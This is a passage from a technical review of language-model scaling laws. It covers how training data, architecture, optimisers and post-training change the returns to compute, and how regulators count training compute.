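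The best way to split a compute budget also depends on the data. For the filtered datasets, the fitted exponent for the best model size ranges from 0.30 to 0.48. At the compute budget of Llama 3.1, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters, the best number of tokens per parameter differs between datasets by a factor of up to 182. Training "compute-optimally" would therefore produce very different models on different data. The factor of 182 is doubtful, though, because Llama's budget is about 20,000 times larger than that of any filtered run. The estimate that removing exact duplicates (17 per cent of the data) makes compute 100 times more effective is doubtful for the same reason, since it was also read off projected curves.

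The simplest explanation of the scaling exponents, that they come from how often common and rare words occur, was also poorly supported. If it were right, datasets with similar word frequencies should have similar scaling exponents. Ardalani and colleagues found a correlation of −0.37 between the word-frequency exponent and the scaling exponent for parameters, and almost none with the one for tokens. This doesn't refute the quantization model, because the skills in that model needn't be single words.

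### Some test texts improve faster than others

The slope also depends on the test text. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 85 models on each of three datasets, with budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. One dataset has only openly licensed text, including a lot of academic and legal writing. Another has filtered web pages, and the third combines web pages with rewritten text. They found the best split between parameters and tokens at each budget, and compared how quickly the loss fell on different tests as compute increased.

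If the losses on two tests are a₁F^(−b₁) and a₂F^(−b₂), where F is compute, their ratio is

(a₁/a₂) × F^(b₂−b₁)

The first factor is a shift, and the exponent is the difference between the slopes. When the slopes are equal, the ratio is the same at every compute budget.

On MMLU, the gaps between subjects mostly closed as compute grew. With the third dataset, a 100-fold increase in compute reduced the loss on science and engineering questions from 2.45 to 1.56 and the loss on humanities questions from 3.16 to about 1.61, a much larger drop. A larger gap remained with the web-only dataset.

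Regional varieties of English didn't converge in this way. With each tenfold increase in compute, the gap with American English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 per cent for Canadian English but widened by 0.5 to 0.9 per cent for Sri Lankan English. Across ten varieties, models improved faster on those with more English speakers online, with a correlation of over 0.8 on each dataset. The number of speakers showed no clear relationship with the size of the initial gap.

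Held and colleagues' formula has no floor, so a test already near its floor will appear to have a shallow slope. Their slopes describe the range they measured and may not hold beyond it.

They also tested the two ways of adding compute separately. Making the model bigger with the number of tokens fixed changed the gaps between varieties of English in much the same way as compute-optimal scaling. Training a 40-million-parameter model on more tokens lowered the loss on every variety but left the gaps almost unchanged. Adding parameters can thus have a different kind of effect from adding tokens, even when both lower the average loss by the same amount.

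### Equal losses, unequal scores

All of this concerns how compute becomes loss. Data matters again when loss becomes performance on a task. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, plotted models' loss on general text against their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. As a model trains, its checkpoints (saved copies) trace a curve. The formula is

L_test = K(L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test

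where each E is the lowest loss that training on that dataset can reach on the text in question, and K and κ are fitted constants.

One study used over 6,000 checkpoints and tested whether models still fell on the old curve when one factor was changed at a time. Changing the training data moved the curve a lot. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture moved it slightly, and changing the model size, context length or optimiser settings made almost no difference.

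Two of their models show how much the data can matter. Both use the Llama design with 417 million parameters and were trained on about 8 billion tokens, so their compute was equal. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the other on C4, an older, more general web collection. Both had an average loss of 3.58 on five general text collections. On benchmark questions, the FineWeb-Edu model had an average loss of 4.04 and the C4 model 4.78. On MMLU, their losses were 2.24 and 5.33, respectively.

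So two datasets can give the same effect of compute on general loss but quite different effects on a benchmark. The result covers only the conversion from one loss to another, so an architecture that stays on the same curve may still need much less compute to reach a given point. Most of the models were small, though the curves looked the same at every size tested.

A study from Apple has the starkest case. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that benchmark accuracy Q, after correction for guessing, follows

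−log Q = A/C^α

when the number of tokens per parameter is fixed. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of 75 per cent web text, 15 per cent code and 10 per cent mathematics problems. Curves fitted to the smaller runs predicted accuracy at up to 6.7 times more compute with an average error of about two percentage points over 12 benchmarks, including code and mathematics.

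Then they trained a second set of models on C4 alone, at 44 budgets from 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. These models' scores rose more than 10 points above chance on eight benchmarks, and the same formula fitted well. Their code and mathematics scores stayed at chance. A 6,000-fold increase in compute thus had no visible effect on code and mathematics scores with C4, but a large, predictable effect with the first dataset. As with Delphi's small models, the C4 models may have learned something that the scores don't show. Krajewski and colleagues conclude that scaling claims are "conditional on the specific data mixture and filtering pipeline used".

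### When the text runs out

So far, developers with more compute have always been able to train on new text, but that may not last. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3 per cent. They ask what a developer with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute should do.

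When the training text is fixed, a developer can still use more compute by going through the text several times (each pass is called an epoch), training a bigger model, or training several models. C ≈ 6ND counts the tokens in every pass, so D can exceed the number of different tokens in the text. Kim and colleagues tried all three options on 200 million tokens of web text. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with only 10 million parameters. Training a 300-million-parameter model for 16 passes takes almost 500 times as much compute as training that small model for one pass.

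With standard settings, extra compute soon stopped helping. Too many passes over the training text made the loss rise because the model was memorising it. A model with 1.4 billion parameters also did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss was 3.75 nats.

The remedy was weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter towards zero during training and discourages memorisation. The usual value is 0.1, but the largest models needed 3.2, about 30 times more. With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes tuned for each size, the loss fell steadily as models grew:

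L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. Even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43.

Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked better still. As the number of 300-million-parameter models in the ensemble grows, the predicted loss approaches 3.34, and three models are enough to beat 3.43. If both the number of models and their size grow without limit, the estimated loss is 3.17, which the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match. That figure relies on extrapolation to infinite compute, but a trained ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched the standard recipe with 3.75 times as much text.

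With the text fixed, "unlimited compute" leads to a loss of 3.43, 3.34 or 3.17, depending on how the developer uses it. Under the standard recipe, more compute eventually raises the loss. Liu and Gore suggest that the number of training steps limits pretraining more than the supply of new text does, so reusing data could keep lowering the loss. Kim and colleagues' results support this only for recipes that prevent memorisation.

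The study also provides some evidence that the slopes are stable. Kim and colleagues repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted the best loss of each recipe against the amount of text. The exponents were all between 0.23 and 0.24, and the floors between 1.89 and 1.96. If the exponents and floors are equal, switching to the better recipe has the same effect as multiplying the amount of text by the same factor at every scale, which is a pure shift. They call this analysis preliminary, and each curve has only four points.

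### Treating the mixture as the treatment

Most developers combine several kinds of text, and the shares have to add up to 100 per cent, so raising one lowers another. Data-mixing laws predict the loss on each kind of text from all the shares. One form that Dai and Zheng describe is

L_i = c_i + k_i × exp(t_i1 h_1 + t_i2 h_2 + …)

where h_j is the share of text of kind j, and t_ij describes how that share affects the loss on kind i. Researchers train small models on many mixtures, fit the constants, and look for the shares with the lowest predicted loss.

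Dai and Zheng explain why the kinds of text affect one another. They assume that every kind requires the same common skills, such as grammar, but different rare ones. A model with limited capacity can learn only some of the rare skills, so more code in the mixture leaves less room for rare facts about history. A larger model has more room, so one might expect the best mixture to change with scale. Ardalani and colleagues found that the best share of rewritten text changes with compute. A scaling recipe therefore has to specify whether the mixture stays fixed as compute grows or changes according to some rule.

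Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALMIX*, describe the choice of data mixture in terms of causal inference. They study fine-tuning, but their definitions would also work for pretraining. The treatment is the set of shares that make up the mixture. The potential outcome Y(t) is the benchmark score a run would reach with mixture t, given the same pool of examples, training budget, recipe, sampling rule and evaluation. Fixing all of these leaves little room for hidden versions of the treatment.

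In one study, researchers fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters 512 times, each time on 100,000 examples from five areas such as coding and mathematics. They drew the mixtures at random, without looking at the pool of examples or at earlier results, so nothing could influence both the mixture and the score. From these runs they estimated how the effect of each area depends on measured features of the pool, such as its writing style, and they used the estimates to choose mixtures for larger pools. With 400,000 examples, the better of their two variants averaged 33.4 over six benchmarks, against 32.6 for the best rival method and 30.5 for equal shares of each area. With 100,000 examples, it led the best rival by only 0.2 points.

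The method estimates a coefficient for each area, which is the effect of raising the logarithm of that area's share while the other shares stay fixed. No developer could make that change, because the shares would no longer add up to 100 per cent. Only the predicted difference between two complete mixtures describes the effect of a change a developer could make. Tang and colleagues also used the small model's results to choose the mixture for a model with 7 billion parameters, which assumes that the best mixture is much the same for a model 14 times as large.

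## How much does it depend on architecture and training method?

Since 2012, developers have also switched to a different kind of network, adopted new optimisers and replaced many smaller parts. To compare old models with new ones, forecasters often convert these changes into compute, using the same compute-equivalent gain that measured the benefit of better data. If a change halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, they count it as a doubling of compute. This conversion is simple when the factor is the same at every scale, but for some changes the factor varies with scale.

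### Putting two recipes on one axis

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain from a new training recipe as a function of compute, f(C). The new recipe needs C/f(C) FLOP to reach the same loss that the old recipe reaches with C FLOP. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by this gain, or the compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. For example, a run of 10²² FLOP with a gain of 3 has an effective compute of 3 × 10²² FLOP.

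Suppose both recipes have the same loss floor, and the loss above it is K/C^γ for the old recipe and K′/C^γ′ for the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (K/K′)^(1/γ′) × C^(1 − γ/γ′)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C disappears and f is a constant. Otherwise the gain grows or shrinks with scale.

In an invented example, an old training recipe has a scaling exponent of 0.1 and a loss 1 nat above the floor at 10¹⁸ FLOP. A tweak to it halves the compute needed to reach any given loss. A redesign has an exponent of 0.125 and the same loss as the old recipe at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

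| Compute with the old recipe | Loss above the floor (nats) | Compute with the tweak | Compute with the redesign | Gain from the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.00 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.63 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 |
| 10²³ | 0.32 | 5 × 10²² | 10²² | 10 |

The tweaked recipe needs half as much compute as the old one to reach the same loss, so its loss curve is the old curve shifted along the log-compute axis. Both recipes can therefore share one compute axis if the compute of each tweaked run is counted double.

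Multiplying the redesign's compute by a single factor doesn't put all its runs on the old curve. If a developer raises the redesign's actual compute from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP, its effective compute rises from 10²³ to 1.8 × 10²⁴. That is an 18-fold increase with the old recipe as the reference, but a tenfold increase with the redesign as the reference. A claim about growth in effective compute is therefore incomplete without a reference recipe.

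### From LSTMs to transformers

Ho and colleagues estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To explain that estimate, Gundlach and colleagues started with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a model and measure the effect. Their baseline model had 3.6 million parameters and was a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats.

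| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| Newer way of encoding word order (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| Rescaling the numbers before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

None of these comes near a factor of 22,000, and they don't simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four parts of the transformer together, the product of the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but they measured a 1.33-fold loss. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably do worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so replacing one part at a time makes each part look more important than it is.

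The larger gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. A transformer instead compares each token directly with the others in its context. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats and fitted a power law to the best losses:

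| Design | Exponent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| Transformer with 2017-style parts | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |

The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss 3.4 nats above the floor, and 29 times less to reach 2.5 nats above it. (The rounded constants in the table give about 7 and 25.) According to the formula for f(C), each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage.

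The figure of 7.9 is also a second test of whether gains multiply. All the separate improvements, including the step from the LSTM to the older transformer, multiply to 21.7. In this case, a forecaster who multiplied published gains to get effective compute would overestimate it by a factor of nearly three.

Gundlach and colleagues treat the two transformers as having the same slope, and they found little difference in slope between AdamW and SGD. So a single axis works fairly well for most of the changes they tested, but fails for the change of network.

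They extend the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that budget, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain. Splitting compute better between parameters and tokens multiplies this by 3.7, and all other changes multiply it by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88 per cent of the total.

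The factor of 3.7 is probably too high. It comes from comparing Kaplan and colleagues' splitting rule with the best split under the loss law, using the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published. With the constants from the 2024 refit, the same comparison gives about 2.4.

The factor of 352 is much less certain, because it requires extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. The largest LSTM run used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule. Even the gain of 29 requires some extrapolation, since the fitted line puts the LSTM's compute at that loss near 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, holding the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860.

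These models are also very weak. With a total loss of 5.3 nats, they typically gave the right token a probability of half a per cent. They read text in pieces of only 128 tokens, which gives a transformer little chance to use distant context. The LSTM might also improve with better settings, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs. The direction of the result is believable, because Kaplan and colleagues also found that transformers improve faster with size than LSTMs, but the exact gain at 2023 budgets is a guess.

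### Parameters that cost no compute

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test mixture-of-experts models. Based on earlier studies, they assumed that these models have a constant twofold gain over dense transformers. Newer studies make that assumption doubtful.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the sub-networks, called experts, so N in C ≈ 6ND has to be the number of active parameters. Ant Group's Ling-mini-beta has 17.5 billion parameters, but only 0.85 billion are active. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Using total parameters would give about 10²³ FLOP, which is about 20 times too high.

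A developer can add experts to a mixture-of-experts model, and usually lower the loss, without using more training compute, so two runs with the same active parameters, tokens and FLOP can differ in loss. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) concludes that scaling laws for dense models don't apply to mixture-of-experts models. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits a law with total parameters, tokens and sparsity, which measures how little of the model each token uses. At every compute budget in that study, greater sparsity lowered the best achievable loss, and the best model had more total parameters and fewer active ones.

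In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed measurement of the gain over dense models. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they kept the arithmetic per token constant and varied the number of experts from 2 to 256, so that between 0.8 and 100 per cent of the experts were active. At each budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the loss fell as the active share fell. They also varied the size of the experts and found that shrinking them too far raised the loss.

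Their law for the gain is

gain = Â^(a + d log C + β log G + γ (log G)²)

where Â is the active share with a small correction, G describes how finely the model divides its experts, and the other letters are fitted constants. (This γ isn't the compute exponent.) The exponent contains log C, so the gain grows with compute. For G = 12, the fitted constants give:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain with 12.5% of experts active | Gain with 3.1% of experts active |
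|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 10²² | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 10²⁴ | 4.8 | 11.5 |

The last two rows extrapolate beyond the runs used to fit the law, but Tian and colleagues tested one prediction near 10²² FLOP. They trained Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used about seven times as much compute and finished with a slightly higher loss.

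That is good evidence for a large gain at one scale. The evidence that the gain grows with scale depends on the smaller runs, which Tian and colleagues deliberately trained on more than three times the compute-optimal number of tokens, as developers often do. The trend may be different for compute-optimal models. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law and not the exponents.

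Gundlach and colleagues' clearest illustration of how the reference affects measured progress is a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose compute grows about fourfold a year. Their gain over LSTMs grows by 63 per cent a year, but their gain over dense transformers doesn't grow at all, because the paper assumes it is always 2. If the gain over dense transformers instead followed Tian and colleagues' law, with 3.1 per cent of experts active, it would grow by about 15 per cent a year. The measured rate of progress would still depend on the reference, but it wouldn't be zero for either one.

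### A disputed gain from better optimisers

Researchers have studied optimisers more closely than any other part of the recipe, and they disagree about whether the gain from newer ones lasts. AdamW, the usual choice, scales the change to each parameter separately. Newer optimisers such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo treat each layer's parameters as a matrix and adjust the whole update together.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Several earlier papers had claimed that their optimiser was twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that tuning AdamW's learning rate alone could make a common baseline twice as fast, so much of the claimed advantage came from weak baselines. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the largest speedup was 1.4 times for the smallest models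 and 1.1 times for the largest. Their fitted curves predict that Muon, one of the alternatives, would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that the larger models had the wrong settings. They derived rules for changing the learning rate with a model's width and depth, and reduced weight decay in proportion to width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a gain of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The gain quickly disappeared when they used the same settings at every size. Muon's gain fell below 1.1 at 1.4 billion parameters even under a rule that works well for AdamW.

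The function f(C) therefore compares two scaling recipes, including their rules for changing the settings. Muon's gain over AdamW has no single value, and even whether it shrinks depends on those rules. The same problem arose in the dispute between Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al., where tuning the optimiser changed the best model size. The measurements are also sensitive to small differences in loss. Qiu et al. point out that with a loss exponent of 0.05, a 2 per cent difference in loss looks like a 40 per cent difference in compute.

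Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, tried to fit a separate loss law for each optimiser, using over 250 runs. The exponents for model size ranged from 0.34 to 0.49, but they moved together with the coefficients when the team left out single runs, so they said little about the optimisers. The team then gave all optimisers the same exponents and two factors of their own:

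L = E + A/(ρ_N N)^α + B/(ρ_D D)^β

An optimiser with ρ_D = 2 trains a model as if there were twice as many tokens. This law has fewer free constants, so it can't match the runs it was fitted to as closely, but it more than halved the error in predicting the loss of a larger model.

For compute-optimal models, the law implies a compute-equivalent gain of ρ_N × ρ_D at every scale. If we treat ρ_N N and ρ_D D as the model size and number of tokens, the budget C is multiplied by ρ_N × ρ_D and everything else stays the same. For Muon, Volkova and colleagues' factors give a gain of 2.0 for one family of models and data and 1.4 for another. So a gain can stay constant as compute grows and still depend on the rest of the recipe.

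The law also predicts that a developer who switches to Muon in the second family should use fewer tokens per parameter, by a factor of about 1.4. Qiu and colleagues measured a similar change, from 9.6 tokens per parameter with AdamW to 7.4 with Muon. This agreement between separate experiments supports constant factors, although Volkova and colleagues assumed equal exponents without testing them directly.

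Other evidence mostly favours a gain that lasts:

- *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds nearly identical exponents across optimisers at large scale, between 0.029 and 0.030.
- *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimiser needs about half of AdamW's compute, with a slightly larger advantage in larger models.
- *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that both optimisers still beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters and trillions of training tokens, which counts against the prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion.

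*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) reports a counterexample in random-feature regression, a simple problem that theorists use in place of a neural network. The exponent for model size was 0.31 with an advanced optimiser and 0.12 with plain gradient descent. The paper leaves open whether anything similar happens in large language models, and experiments on language models so far suggest that it doesn't.

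Even when an optimiser's gain is constant, its size depends on how we measure compute. The 6ND rule leaves out the optimiser's own arithmetic, which takes longer for the matrix methods. In one of Volkova and colleagues' families, SOAP's gain was equivalent to having 2.6 times the tokens, but only 1.4 times the training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) finds that Muon beats AdamW in every comparison with equal data, but that AdamW leads on language when both have the same measured training time. In that test, a standard implementation of Muon spent over half the training time on the optimiser step.

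The choice of outcome can even reverse the result. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared models after fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset. With enough pretraining data, the AdamW models did better than the Muon models, and larger models reached that point with fewer tokens per parameter. So a gain of 1.4 in pretraining loss can't be treated as a gain in the finished model's performance at its intended use.

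### When does a small change in slope matter?

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that some changes within transformers do alter the slope. In their most successful design, they start by training a shallower model and later deepen it by copying a block of its layers. The gain over an ordinary transformer rose from 1.30 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.55 at 10²⁰.

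A smaller change rescaled the numbers passing between blocks of layers and added back the output of an early block. It left the number of parameters and FLOP unchanged, but its gain rose from 1.12 to 1.25 over the same range. By contrast, an ordinary transformer with more layers for its width had a constant gain of 1.08. Chen and colleagues note that constant gains are more common.

They tuned every design separately. When they used the ordinary transformer's settings for the design with rescaling, that design's advantage in slope disappeared. Researchers who test a new design with the old settings may therefore wrongly conclude that it has a constant gain, or none.

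To test the trend, Chen and colleagues trained a growing model of 7.4 billion parameters with eight times the compute of the largest run in their fit. Its loss was 0.03 nats below the forecast. The fitted curves give a gain of 1.8 at that scale and 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP. The test supports a steep curve for the growing model, but the gain also depends on the extrapolated curve for the ordinary model.

Chen and colleagues' gain from growing the model rises by about 9 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues treat a change in slope of about this size as negligible. Their exponents of 0.093 for modern transformers and 0.089 for older ones imply a rise of about 10 per cent for the same increase in compute. Whether we call such a gain constant depends on how far we want to extrapolate.

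The table below shows what would happen if a forecaster measured each gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP and assumed it stayed the same up to 10²⁴. The table extends each study's trend well beyond its data, so only the rough sizes are meaningful.

| Change | Change in the gain per tenfold increase in compute | Factor by which the gain changes from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern transformer (Gundlach and colleagues) | +90% | 48 |
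| Dense to mixture-of-experts, 3.1% active (Tian and colleagues) | +26% | 4 |
| Older to modern transformer (Gundlach and colleagues) | +10% | 1.8 |
| Growing the model during training (Chen and colleagues) | +9% | 1.7 |
| AdamW to Muon, settings scaled correctly (Qiu and colleagues) | about 0 | about 1 |
| AdamW to Muon (Wen and colleagues) | −12% | 0.5 |

For most changes within dense transformers, the error in effective compute is at most about a factor of two, while compute grows a million-fold. With the compute exponent of 0.178 from the 2024 refit, a factor of two in effective compute changes the loss above the floor by about 12 per cent. A forecaster looking one or two orders of magnitude ahead could reasonably use a constant gain and a single compute axis for these models.

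Forecasting for mixture-of-experts models requires expressing the gain as a function of compute and specifying the number of experts. LSTMs and transformers need separate curves. Nobody can tell in advance which kind of change the next architecture will be, and small experiments may not reveal it, because an architecture with a steeper curve can perform no better than the old one at small scale.

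## Where does post-training compute fit?

Nearly all the results so far concern pretraining, but the models people use have also gone through post-training. Post-training uses compute that 6ND leaves out. It also changes the outcome of interest, because developers use it to improve answers rather than text prediction.

Post-training used to take little compute compared with pretraining. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put the reinforcement learning (RL) compute for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to its successor, o3. If R1-Zero's RL compute grew tenfold and its pretraining compute stayed the same, RL would make up 27 per cent of the two combined.

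### What counts as training compute?

For fine-tuning, 6ND still approximates training compute if D is the number of tokens in the training examples. In RL, the model first generates its own answers, called rollouts, and then learns from their rewards. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes about 6N, so each rollout token takes about 8N operations if the model trains on it once.

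Post-training may also involve running other models. A reward model may score the rollouts, or a stronger "teacher" model may write the examples, which is one form of distillation. Developers also discard a lot of generated text, and some runs fail. Studies differ in how much of this compute they count. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* (2026), for instance, includes the compute used to evaluate rewards.

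The unit matters too. Khatri and colleagues measure compute in GPU-hours, and in their usual set-up 64 GPUs write rollouts while 16 update the model. Writing therefore takes 80 per cent of the GPU-hours, although by the rule above it is only a quarter of the FLOP. (Their GPUs are also a newer type than DeepSeek's, so an hour on one isn't an hour on the other.)

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, even if some of the data is discarded. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps 10 would count the compute for all 100. The total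 also includes compute used to train any existing weights that the developer merges into the model.

Developers need not count compute used to generate public synthetic data, train teacher or reward models, or evaluate models. They can also leave out failed experiments that improved the model only through what researchers learned from them.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The definition is much shorter than the Commission's and doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models or failed runs, so a developer has to decide whether compute used to generate fine-tuning examples counts toward the total.

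### Two models with the same 6ND

Suppose two developers each pretrain a model with 100 billion parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens, using the same recipe. In both cases 6ND is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The first developer then fine-tunes on 10 billion tokens of human-written examples, which adds less than 0.1 per cent. The second does much more:

| Second developer's compute | FLOP | Counts towards the EU threshold? |
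|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| A teacher with 400 billion parameters writes 500 billion tokens, which stay private | 4.0 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on the best 50 billion of those tokens | 0.3 × 10²³ | Yes |
| RL with 1 trillion rollout tokens | 8.0 × 10²³ | Yes |
| An earlier RL run, half as long, that failed | 4.0 × 10²³ | No |
| Training the teacher on 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | No |

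(Rollouts aren't among the Commission's examples, but they are private text that a model generates for training, so the rule on synthetic data seems to cover them.)

By the Commission's count, the first model stays at 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second reaches 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. If the second developer published the teacher's text, that total would fall to 9.8 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, even though the model would be the same. Counting every row gives 4.7 × 10²⁵.

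The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, a margin that here is more than twice the total post-training compute that counts.

These rules give developers a number they can estimate, which a law needs. A causal question may require counting different compute. An estimate of what another 10²⁴ FLOP would do for the second developer can leave out the teacher's compute, because the teacher already exists, but the total needed to build such a model from scratch has to include it.

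### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues give the fullest account of how RL compute affects performance. They measure the pass rate R, the share of correct answers on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training, and fit

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is RL compute, R₀ is the initial pass rate, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

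For their final recipe, called ScaleRL, one of the fits has a B of about 2. With that value, raising compute from a tenth of C_mid to C_mid brings 49 per cent of the possible gain. The next tenfold increase brings another 49 per cent, and the one after that brings 1 per cent. So the effect of ten times more RL compute depends heavily on where the run starts, even with a fixed recipe. (They leave roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, so the curve doesn't describe the very beginning.)

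The study took over 400,000 GPU-hours. Its longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 0.645, and the real curve was levelling off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves everything.

Different recipes have different ceilings. Khatri and colleagues started from a common baseline and changed one thing at a time, usually in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They tested the last four rows below in other set-ups, some of them much longer:

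| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A newer loss function (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher ceiling |
| Writing rollouts continuously instead of in rounds | Similar ceiling, reached sooner |
| Different ways of normalising rewards | Little difference |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
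| Larger batches | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| A larger mixture-of-experts model | Much higher ceiling, and passes the smaller model with a sixth of its RL compute |
| Fewer problems per batch with more rollouts for each, or the reverse | Almost none |

The last row is a rare case in which versions of the treatment really do seem irrelevant, at least for batches of moderate size.

A compute-equivalent gain can't fully describe a higher performance ceiling, just as it can't fully describe a lower loss floor. Short runs can also be misleading, because longer rollouts and larger batches look worse at first.

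But whether a change affects the ceiling or the speed depends on the rest of the recipe, just as the effect of one part of a transformer depends on the other parts. Khatri and colleagues also reversed one choice at a time in the finished ScaleRL recipe, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these variants reached about the same ceiling, within an error margin of 0.02, and differed mainly in speed. Going back to the old loss function, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly moved the ceiling. Higher-precision arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of ScaleRL was in place, but it still helped the larger model.

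### How pretraining changes the return on RL

Khatri and colleagues kept the starting model fixed within each curve, whereas Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They used chess because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and then used RL on puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of a solution.

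From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they derived a joint law for the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt:

R = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C_RL − 20)

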